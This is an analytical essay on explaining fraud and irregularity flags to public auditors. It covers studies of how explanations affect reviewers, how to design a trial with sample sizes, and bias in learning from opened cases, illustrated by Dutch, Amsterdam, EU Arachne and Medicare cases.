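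Suppose that explanations raise one of three analysts' precision by 20 percentage points, leave another's unchanged, and lower the third's by 5. The average gain is 5 points, but a 95% interval for the average gain among analysts in general runs from about −28 to 38. The interval would hardly narrow if each analyst reviewed thousands more payments, because the uncertainty comes from differences between analysts. With ten analysts who varied as much, the interval would extend about 9 points either side of the average.

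Panels of four or five reviewers are still useful at the design stage. They can find a confusing label or a missing document in an afternoon, but their approval doesn't show that the explanations work.

### Experiments with public decisions

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to an audit office's work. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands. They made some decisions without algorithmic support. For others, they received either a machine-learning suggestion, shown with only its level of certainty, or a suggestion from written rules that they could inspect. The researchers deliberately made half of the suggestions wrong.

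Participants decided 23.2 of the 30 cases correctly on their own, 24.7 with machine learning, and 25.8 with the rules. Anyone who always followed the suggestions would have got only 15 right, so most participants were not following them blindly. The published variances imply a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.2 cases for the advantage of the rules over machine learning.

This result is encouraging for explanations that people can inspect, but the study didn't isolate their effect. The two systems reached their suggestions differently, so the rule-based system's mistakes may have been easier to spot even with the rules hidden. A better comparison would have shown the same suggestions without the rules. Most participants were master's students, with only a few civil servants, and the "experienced" group included international students who had once applied for a visa themselves. Participants also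 couldn't choose to investigate further, which is often the right decision at triage.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real officials, the staff of a child-welfare hotline who use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Some of the scores they saw were wrong. The study found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in these cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare, and staff could see the correct information in their own data systems.

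This evidence is valuable because the staff were doing their ordinary work and the errors were real. It suggests that access to the original record protects people from being misled by a wrong score. An exact breakdown of the miscalculated score would not have given the same protection.

In *Sibyl* (2021), child-welfare screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, also reviewed displays of how much each factor contributed to a risk score. The study identified a list of these contributions as a promising way to make the risk model easier to use, but left the effect on decisions to future work. It is therefore evidence only that people like explanations or find them clear.

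Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers still know too little about how officials respond to algorithms. In their own experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. The researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over discriminatory benefit-fraud checks, so how common it is among officials remains uncertain.

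An audit office runs the risk that a weak reason will satisfy a reviewer who already distrusts a supplier. "Fast payment" might seem damning when the supplier is an unfamiliar family firm and trivial when it is a national contractor. Small firms could then face more investigations even if reviewers' average accuracy stayed the same.

### Rules, bars or similar cases?

There are many kinds of explanation for the same flag. The table shows four for the flag on the £42,000 cleaning payment. The rule and past cases in it are invented.

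| Format | What the auditor would read |
|---|---|
| Contributions | Amount 9, speed 4, number of payments 1 |
| Broken rule | Cleaning payments made within a week of the invoice are usually below £15,000; this one was £42,000 |
| Similar cases | Reviewers dismissed 17 of the 20 most similar past flags |
| What would have avoided the flag | A payment below about £29,300 |

People seem to prefer rules as explanations. In *PARs*, Feng (2023) asked 30 regular users of anomaly detection systems to rank the explanation formats of six methods, using one example about a water tank. Feng's own format gave the rule that the anomaly had broken, which was that the valve should be open if the water level is above 10 and the pump is on. In the example, the valve was closed. Twenty-four users ranked this format first, and its average rank was 1.4. A different kind of rule came second with 2.3, while Shapley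 values averaged 4.1. The experts at Achmea also preferred rules.

A broken rule has an advantage over a list of contributions because it shows what the auditor should have expected to see. But Feng told participants to assume that all the explanations were accurate, and the participants made no decisions. In practice, rules can be wrong or weak. Feng's software accepts a rule if more than 90% of the training records that meet its conditions also match its prediction. If an ordinary record meets the conditions of ten independent rules that barely pass this threshold, it has a 65% chance of breaking at least one. A display of broken rules should therefore show how many ordinary records break each rule.

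Similar cases also suit triage, because they show what happened to earlier flags like this one. But those outcomes are earlier reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers wrongly dismissed a type of flag, the display will encourage the next reviewer to dismiss it too, and a count such as "17 of 20 dismissed" will make that decision seem objective. It would be safer to count only outcomes confirmed by a full check.

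Janssen and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that rules people can inspect help them decide, although it compared two algorithms rather than two explanations of the same one. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in any outcome between the three ways of calculating contributions. For now, an office has better reason to choose a format by how easily its staff can check it than by the mathematics behind it.

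### Explanations written by language models

Many offices will be tempted to have a language model turn the contributions into a paragraph for the auditor. For the cleaning payment, it might write: "The council paid £42,000, well above the average of £12,000 for cleaning contractors, and paid after 5 days instead of the usual 25. This suggests that an officer hurried an inflated invoice through." The first sentence is faithful to the score, but the second adds a cause that nothing in the contributions supports.

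Invented causes are probably more dangerous than wrong numbers. A program can check every figure in the paragraph against the score, but a phrase such as "consistent with collusion" is harder to detect. The experts at Achmea inferred causes even from plain bars and rules, so a fluent story about a dishonest officer could be very persuasive.

An office can test whether the generated paragraph matches the score before any auditor sees it. One test is to swap the contributions of amount and speed, leave the rest of the record alone, and generate the paragraph again. A faithful paragraph should then lead with speed. If it still leads with the amount, the model is writing what people generally say about suspicious payments. Another test is to ask a colleague to rank the reasons by importance from the paragraph alone. If the colleague's ranking often differs from the score's, the text has lost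 the information the decomposition was meant to provide.

If the model's input includes free text from the supplier, such as an invoice description of "emergency flood repair", the generated paragraph may present that claim as an established innocent explanation. The paragraph should attribute the claim to the supplier and name the document that would confirm it.

For explaining a score with three or four parts, a fixed template is better than a language model. A template that produces "The amount contributes 9 of 14 points: £42,000, against an average of £12,000" takes a few lines of code and can't add speculation. Language models could be more useful for finding the work order or summarising a long contract. The screen should show those results separately, because they add information about the payment and don't explain its score.

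### A trial that an audit office could run

An office can test whether its explanations help by running a trial on closed cases, where a wrong decision harms nobody. It should draw flags at random from a past queue, including those that reviewers dismissed, because using only investigated flags would leave out most of the work of triage.

Three arms are enough:

1. The record and the score.
2. The record, the score and its parts.
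3. The record, the score and a sham explanation, which lists true facts from the same record, chosen at random, in the same layout as the parts.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the first arm is essential. Five anaesthetists tried to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a system that showed predictions and explanations than with neither, but nobody tested the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The sham arm tests whether the choice of reasons matters or whether any tidy list makes people look more carefully.

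Each auditor should work in all three arms, in a random order, and see each flag only once. A strict auditor then affects every arm equally, and practice doesn't favour any one arm. Auditors might still learn from the explanations what to look for and apply this in the score-only arm, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are. An office with many auditors could avoid this by assigning each auditor to only one arm.

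A senior auditor should judge whether each flag is true without seeing the score, its parts or the reviewer's decision, to avoid the anchoring that may have affected the Prozorro labels. The senior auditor must also check the dismissed flags, or at least a random sample, because reviewers could raise their precision by pursuing only the most obvious cases. For each arm, the office should report the precision of the cases opened and the number of true flags dismissed.

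To measure over-reliance, the office can plant wrong flags by entering the lot total in the unit-price field of a proper purchase. The score and its largest part will then be high for a reason that the invoice disproves. The office can count how often reviewers open a case without finding the error, and about 80 such flags per arm would be enough to detect a rise in this rate from 20% to 40%. It could also include a few irregular payments whose problem isn't covered by the displayed parts, such as a recent change of bank details, to test whether reviewers stop looking once they have accounted for the listed reasons. To test for selective adherence, it could swap suppliers' names between otherwise identical records.

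The trial should record how long a reviewer spends on each flag and list follow-up work and escalations separately, because dismissing a flag one minute faster saves no time if a colleague has to reopen it.

The number of flags depends on how small an improvement the office wants to detect. An explanation can't change the precision of the flags themselves, since the score has already selected them, but it can change the precision of the cases that reviewers choose to pursue. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each arm needs about

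n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in precision from 30% to 40% takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 350, pursued flags per arm. If reviewers pursue half of the flags they see, the office needs about 700 flags per arm, or 2,100 across the three arms. At half an hour per flag, that is 1,050 hours of work, or about three weeks for ten auditors. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly four times as many flags.

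The required sample size, n, grows further if each auditor works in only one arm, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pursued flags per auditor and ρ measures how similar one auditor's results are to each other. If each auditor pursues 50 flags and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and each arm needs about 1,200 pursued flags and 25 auditors.

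Few councils could run such a trial alone, but several that use the same score could share one. The designer of the York index expects it to speed up triage, but would need roughly this kind of trial to find out whether it does. A smaller office could still run the planted-error test, which needs far fewer flags and addresses the more urgent question of whether its explanations lead auditors to accept a bad score.

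## Using explained flags in a working audit office

Suppose a council's audit office has 180 hours a month for reviewing flags. Triage takes 40 minutes per flag, and a colleague then spends ten minutes approving the decision. Reviewers pursue one flag in five, and each of those takes another five hours. The average flag therefore takes 1 hour and 50 minutes. If the office also sets aside 30 hours for randomly chosen cases, it can handle about 80 flags a month. Dividing the 180 hours by the triage time alone would give 270.

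These figures are invented, but any office can substitute its own. If an office ignores follow-up work when it sets the queue, flags will pile up, and reviewers will be tempted to dismiss some without checking them.

### From queue to decision

The office should start by limiting the queue to what it can review, here the 80 highest-scoring records a month, instead of flagging everything above a fixed score. This prevents hurried dismissals, but record 81 gets no review, even if it is almost as unusual as record 80. Managers should see each month's cut-off score, because a rising cut-off is a good argument for more staff.

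Next, the reviewer reads the record and, before seeing the score, writes down a first judgement and a sentence explaining it. This takes about three minutes. The score can't anchor a judgement she has already recorded, and the office can later count how often she changed her mind after seeing the score and its parts, and whether she was right to. She still knows that most records in the queue scored highly, which can influence her first judgement. Mixing in unmarked random cases helps a little. She should be free to revise her first judgement, since a good score can help her correct a mistake.

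Most of the work comes at the start, when someone has to link each component of the anomaly score to the document that would confirm or explain it. The screen then shows the components' contributions beside the full record and a few comparable cases, so the reviewer is less likely to treat the list of contributions as the whole file.

Ding, Seleznev and colleagues (2023), in *From Explanation to Action*, built a screen of this kind for financial fraud. It groups similar anomalies so that an analyst can recognise a harmless pattern, such as a spike in Christmas sales, across many records at once. When the analyst confirms that a group is fraudulent, the software proposes rules for catching similar cases, which the analyst can edit. Three fraud analysts tried it in case studies. Grouping could save a council hours if one annual price rise explained 30 flags, but a wrong judgement about the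 group would dismiss all 30.

The reviewer should log why she dismissed or pursued the flag and name the document she checked, which takes about two minutes. The log must let later readers distinguish "invoice matches work order" from "no time to check", because the second reason is no evidence that the payment was proper.

Finally, a second person approves the decision, which takes about 13 hours a month for 80 flags. This stops one person's error or favouritism from settling a case. The approver should read the record before seeing the colleague's decision, or she will tend to agree with it. An office short of time could have her review every decision to pursue a flag but only a random fifth of dismissals.

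The score should have no further influence once an investigation starts. According to Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff carrying out welfare checks investigated everyone in the same way, whether the risk model or another method had selected them. But the city stopped developing an improved model because it could not rule out bias in the selection itself.

### Learning only from opened cases

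An audit office learns whether a payment was irregular only if someone opens the case, and the score largely determines which cases are opened. As a result, a component of the score can appear to predict irregularities even when it doesn't.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 payments are fast, and 2% of both fast and slow payments are irregular. The score adds points for speed, so reviewers open 500 fast payments and only 50 slow ones. They find ten irregular fast payments and one irregular slow one. Because ten of the eleven confirmed cases are fast, speed looks like an excellent warning sign, even though fast payments are no more likely to be irregular.

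If the office then trains a model and counts unopened payments as proper, the irregular share is 1% for fast payments and about 0.011% for slow ones. The model will rate fast payments as about 90 times riskier. Reviewers will then open even more fast payments, and next year's data will seem to support the model even more strongly.

Comparing only the opened cases gives the right answer here, since 2% of each kind were irregular. But that works only if reviewers chose the 50 slow payments at random. In practice, offices often open an unflagged case because of a tip. If tips are usually right, slow payments will look riskier than they are, and fast payments may even seem safer than slow ones.

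The office therefore needs to check some randomly chosen unflagged cases. The 30 hours set aside each month cover ten cases at three hours each. Each case needs a full check, because a reviewer who takes a quick look at a record with no listed reasons will nearly always dismiss it. If a year's 120 cases contain nothing irregular, the office can be fairly confident that less than about 2.5% of unflagged records are irregular. A sample of this size is enough to reveal a large blind spot, but far too small to test a single component. Random checks also fall on people who have given no cause for suspicion, which is a serious concern for home visits but hardly matters for invoices.

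Before retraining a model on reviewers' verdicts, the office should audit those verdicts so that the model doesn't learn reviewers' mistakes. A senior auditor decides a sample of cases again without seeing the score or the earlier verdict, and the office compares confirmation rates between reviewers, score components and groups of suppliers. Rechecking fifty cases a year would take 50 hours if each takes an hour. The office should also leave flags that nobody had time to check out of the training data, and give randomly selected cases more weight, since each one represents many unflagged records.

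Ugale recommends building this kind of scrutiny into pilots and audit frameworks, so that agencies examine how people use a tool as well as how accurate it is. Five government systems show what can happen when agencies don't do this, or do it late.

| System | Form of the score | What reviewers saw | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare-benefits model | Learned from past cases | High-risk applications, without reasons | No longer in use |
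| Dutch student-grant profile | Points for three criteria | The score, all three criteria, and personal details | Withdrawn in June 2023 |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Explainable boosting machine | A label; public accounts do not describe the screen | Stopped in November 2023 |
| EU's Arachne | Predefined risk indicators | Overall, category and indicator scores | Replaced by Arachne+ in 2026 |
| Medicare's Fraud Prevention System | About 250 models | Provider risk scores; the reasons shown are unclear | In use |

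### Reasons withheld and reasons in full view

The Dutch childcare-benefits model became public in 2019. The national government had hoped its risk profiles would help spot fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed families into debt and led the government to resign in 2021.

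Amnesty International reported that year that the civil servants who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the model had selected each one. Without the reasons, a reviewer can't notice that the model has relied on something irrelevant, and a parent can't dispute it. It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the way officials treated the families afterwards. But withholding the reasons removed one of the few chances to catch a mistake early.

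The student-grant profile was very different because its reasons were fully visible. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used it from 2012 to 2023 to find students who wrongly claimed the grant for living away from home. The profile added up weights for type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. A vocational course, a younger age and a shorter distance all raised the score, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

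DUO later commissioned a review from the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The resulting report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), describes the lists from which staff chose students for home visits. The lists showed the score and the three criteria, as well as each student's name, address and date of birth.

DUO considered the profile effective. Its checks found wrongful claims in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with 3.6% and 3.8% in random samples from 2014 and 2017. The roughly tenfold difference came from the whole process, including staff's manual choices, so it doesn't show that each criterion helped.

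The random samples allowed Algorithm Audit to test each criterion separately. Only distance had consistent support, and only for some bands, such as one metre to one kilometre. The samples covered 387 and 293 students and together contained only about 25 wrongful claims, so a larger sample might have supported age or education too. DUO had used both for a decade without adequate evidence for or against them. It had based the weights on a 2010 data study, and no documentation survives of how it chose that study's control group. If staff had picked those students by hand, the groups they were more inclined to check could have received higher weights, and then more checks.

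Seeing the reasons also didn't stop staff from counting one of them twice. In 2014, students registered at zero kilometres from their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as average to be selected for a home visit. The probable cause was an instruction to look for living situations such as a young student registered close to the parents or with relatives, even though the score had already counted age and distance. Ugale's warning about the pull of familiar fraud patterns applies here, except that DUO had written the pattern into its instructions.

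An office can reduce this risk by marking on the screen which facts the score has already counted. Algorithm Audit also suggests hiding students' identities and showing staff only the score and the relevant criteria. Auditors of suppliers sometimes need names, for example to check who owns a firm, but they could make a first judgement before seeing the names.

DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in court judgments and letters to parliament. Yet Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. The formula didn't show which students tended to score highly, but the outcomes did. In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background.

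DUO held no data on students' backgrounds, so the national statistics office later supplied figures. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk was low. Hiding the score would not have solved the problem, because people were also selecting students unevenly.

Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the profile discriminatory and unlawful because its criteria had no objective justification. In a 2024 written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that a student's type of education had not been relevant enough to use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which re-examined data on 298,882 students, also describes how this simple, rule-based profile contributed to indirect discrimination.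 The government apologised, and the minister later proposed to compensate the students, accepting that some who had deliberately abused the grant would also receive money.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for unequal treatment before it went live. The model was an explainable boosting machine that scored applicants on 15 features, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city wanted to investigate fewer people who had done nothing wrong, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

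The city described its safeguards in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also received training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. The entry states that the algorithm showed which data had led to a label, but not whether the first employee saw those data or only the label, so the pilot can't show whether the explanations helped.

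The readable design did help people outside the office. The city explained the variables to an advisory council of benefit recipients and their representatives, who objected to some of them, including year of birth. The developers then removed potentially discriminatory variables, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site that describes the project. The council still wanted the city to stop the project because it considered the model disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

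Removing suspicious variables was not enough. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed group totals that the city had calculated for it. In one comparison, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The first measure suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the second suggests bias against Dutch applicants. An auditor could not see either pattern in the contributions to one applicant's score, even if those contributions were exact.

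The city decided to equalise the first measure. It reweighted past cases in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared in testing. In the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

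Accounts conflict on whether the pilot improved efficiency. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review of each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which would have made a direct comparison impossible. An office planning a pilot should run both methods on the same cases and publish the results together.

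More than half of the model's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model sent every application scoring above 0.56 for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that this threshold was probably too low. Limiting the queue to the number of cases staff could review would have prevented the extra investigations, but not the reversed bias.

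The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 for consultants. It then went back to screening by caseworkers, even though its own tests had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This makes the decision to stop harder to judge, because the screening was still biased without the model.

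DUO and Amsterdam both had scores that people could read, but only Amsterdam measured wrong flags by group before relying on its score. An office that lacks the data to do this should arrange for a statistics agency to supply group totals before it starts. For company invoices, an office could compare small firms with large ones and new suppliers with established ones.

### Arachne's many indicators

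Arachne scores projects, contracts and companies that receive EU money. It combines data from national authorities with outside information on company ownership and sanctions. Version 2.0 of the old Arachne system kept every overall, category and indicator score and the details used to calculate it, so users could trace a high score to particular facts. They could also see whether a score had changed since an earlier week.

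Arachne+ replaced the old Arachne system between 28 April and 30 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?*. The Commission says the new system will target audits better, reduce administrative work and never make automatic decisions. It has 78 indicators, down from 107. If the indicators were independent and each flagged 1% of ordinary projects, this change would cut the share of ordinary projects with at least one warning only from about 66% to 54%.

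National authorities can choose whether to use Arachne+, but they will have to supply data from 2028. Until then, a low score may simply reflect missing data. By the end of 2027, the Commission will assess the tool's readiness based on its links with other systems, its indicators, its use of AI, and data protection. None of these criteria directly concerns whether auditors find more irregularities with the scores than without them. The Commission's description also gives no confirmation rate for high scores. Some national guidance is already available, including the Slovenian government's *Priročnik Arachne+* (2026), a manual for checking spending under the country's recovery plan. Authorities that write such manuals could ask staff to log the outcome of every high score, which would provide this rate.

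### Medicare's search for explainable methods

Medicare's anti-fraud centre has about 500 staff for the 4 to 5 million claims that arrive each day, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person, its head, Jeneen Iwugo, told FedScoop in *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* (2026). About 250 models run daily to show staff where to look first. Since early 2025, CMS has brought together lawyers, inspectors and other staff for three hours twice a week to decide which payments to stop in the highest-risk cases. Iwugo said that these meetings saved almost $2 billion in less than a year.

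GAO's 2026 report doesn't make clear which reasons contractors see with a risk score. CMS probably also has a feedback problem, because it judges its models partly by the actions they lead to and sets the contractors' priorities. A model for a low-priority service could lead to few actions because contractors seldom pursue its leads, even if those leads are good. CMS also considers information about current schemes and suggestions from contractors, which reduces this risk. It could reduce the risk further by having contractors fully investigate a few randomly chosen leads from every model.

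Wrong decisions can be expensive for a provider. CMS imposed 537 payment suspensions in 2025 and was holding $5.7 billion at the end of the year. Iwugo said the agency avoided any action that carried legal risk before 2025, but now weighs that risk against the possible savings. Acting faster can stop a fraudulent provider before the money disappears, but it also gives honest providers less time to explain unusual bills.

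In August 2025, CMS invited companies and researchers to propose explainable methods for finding anomalies in Medicare claims. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS launches ‘chili cook-off’ AI competition to tackle Medicare fraud*, CMS argued that detecting a pattern is not enough to determine fraud, and that people need to understand what is driving the pattern. The call drew 259 proposals. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026) reports that 53% used rules, 50% used SHAP or LIME, and 49% used networks of related providers or patients. Explainability made up 20% of the first-round score.

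Ten finalists then analysed claims from a random 5% of patients. The winner, the actuarial firm Milliman, contrasted its "glass box" with typical models that give "a single, non-decomposable score". Its system gives investigators data on each component of a provider's risk. The firm found $870 million in payments to the most anomalous 0.5% of providers, which it scaled up to $17.4 billion for all of Medicare. Both figures cover all payments to such providers, much of which may have been for proper care. Milliman also says the model independently identified providers under investigation by the Department of Justice, but does not say how many in its summary.

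An expert panel judged the entries, and the competition report describes no trial in which investigators worked with and without the explanations. It is also unclear how far CMS has adopted the winning model. GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection* states that CMS will use it, while CMS's report says only that several entries showed potential for its existing work. CMS would be well placed to run a trial of the explanations because it has many cases and contractors in five regions.

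### When suppliers know the components

Explaining a flag to suppliers helps them dispute it, but can also teach them how to avoid the next one. The Dutch State used this argument to keep SyRI secret. The argument has some force, since Medicare's contractors told GAO that fraudsters may switch to other services after an investigation, and that a scheme caught in one region may reappear in another. But fraudsters can learn what to avoid from the investigations themselves, so secrecy would delay adaptation more than prevent it.

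Making the criteria public also seems to have done little harm to DUO's checks. The share of checks that found wrongful claims was only slightly lower in 2019 than in 2014, even though the criteria had been public for seven years by 2019. This is weak evidence, because few students read letters to parliament and staff also selected cases by hand. A large supplier with a lawyer would probably study published criteria more closely than students do.

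How easily a supplier can adapt depends on how the components combine. The £42,000 cleaning payment scored 14, against a threshold of 8. If the contractor had waited the usual 25 days for its money, the score would have fallen only to 10. If it had also split the bill into three invoices of £14,000, the amount would have added almost nothing, but five payments in a month would have added 9, enough to trigger a flag. Two invoices of £21,000, both paid after 25 days, would have scored 0.81 for the amount and 4 for the number of payments, which is below the threshold. A contractor that knew the formula could work this out in minutes. The office could prevent this by adding up invoices for the same job before scoring them.

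Procurement red flags also differ in how hard they are to avoid. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2020), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, used machine learning to test which features of Italian calls for tenders best detected corruption risk. The most effective flags concerned discretionary ways of choosing a contractor, compliance with the minimum time for submitting bids, and subcontracting. A corrupt official can easily extend a deadline by a day to meet the minimum, but giving up discretion over who wins is much harder because favouring a bidder may depend on it. An office should therefore rely more on components that people can change only by giving up some of the gain from corruption. It should also retest its flags after publishing them, since results from past tenders can't show how officials will behave once they know what auditors look for.

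A reasonable compromise is to publish the components and tell a flagged supplier which ones contributed to the flag, but keep the timing of random checks secret. The office can use its own data to check whether suppliers are adapting. If invoices above £10,000 need a second signature, it can count those between £9,500 and £10,000 every month. A jump from 40 to 120 after the rule becomes public would be a good reason to look for bills split to stay under the limit.
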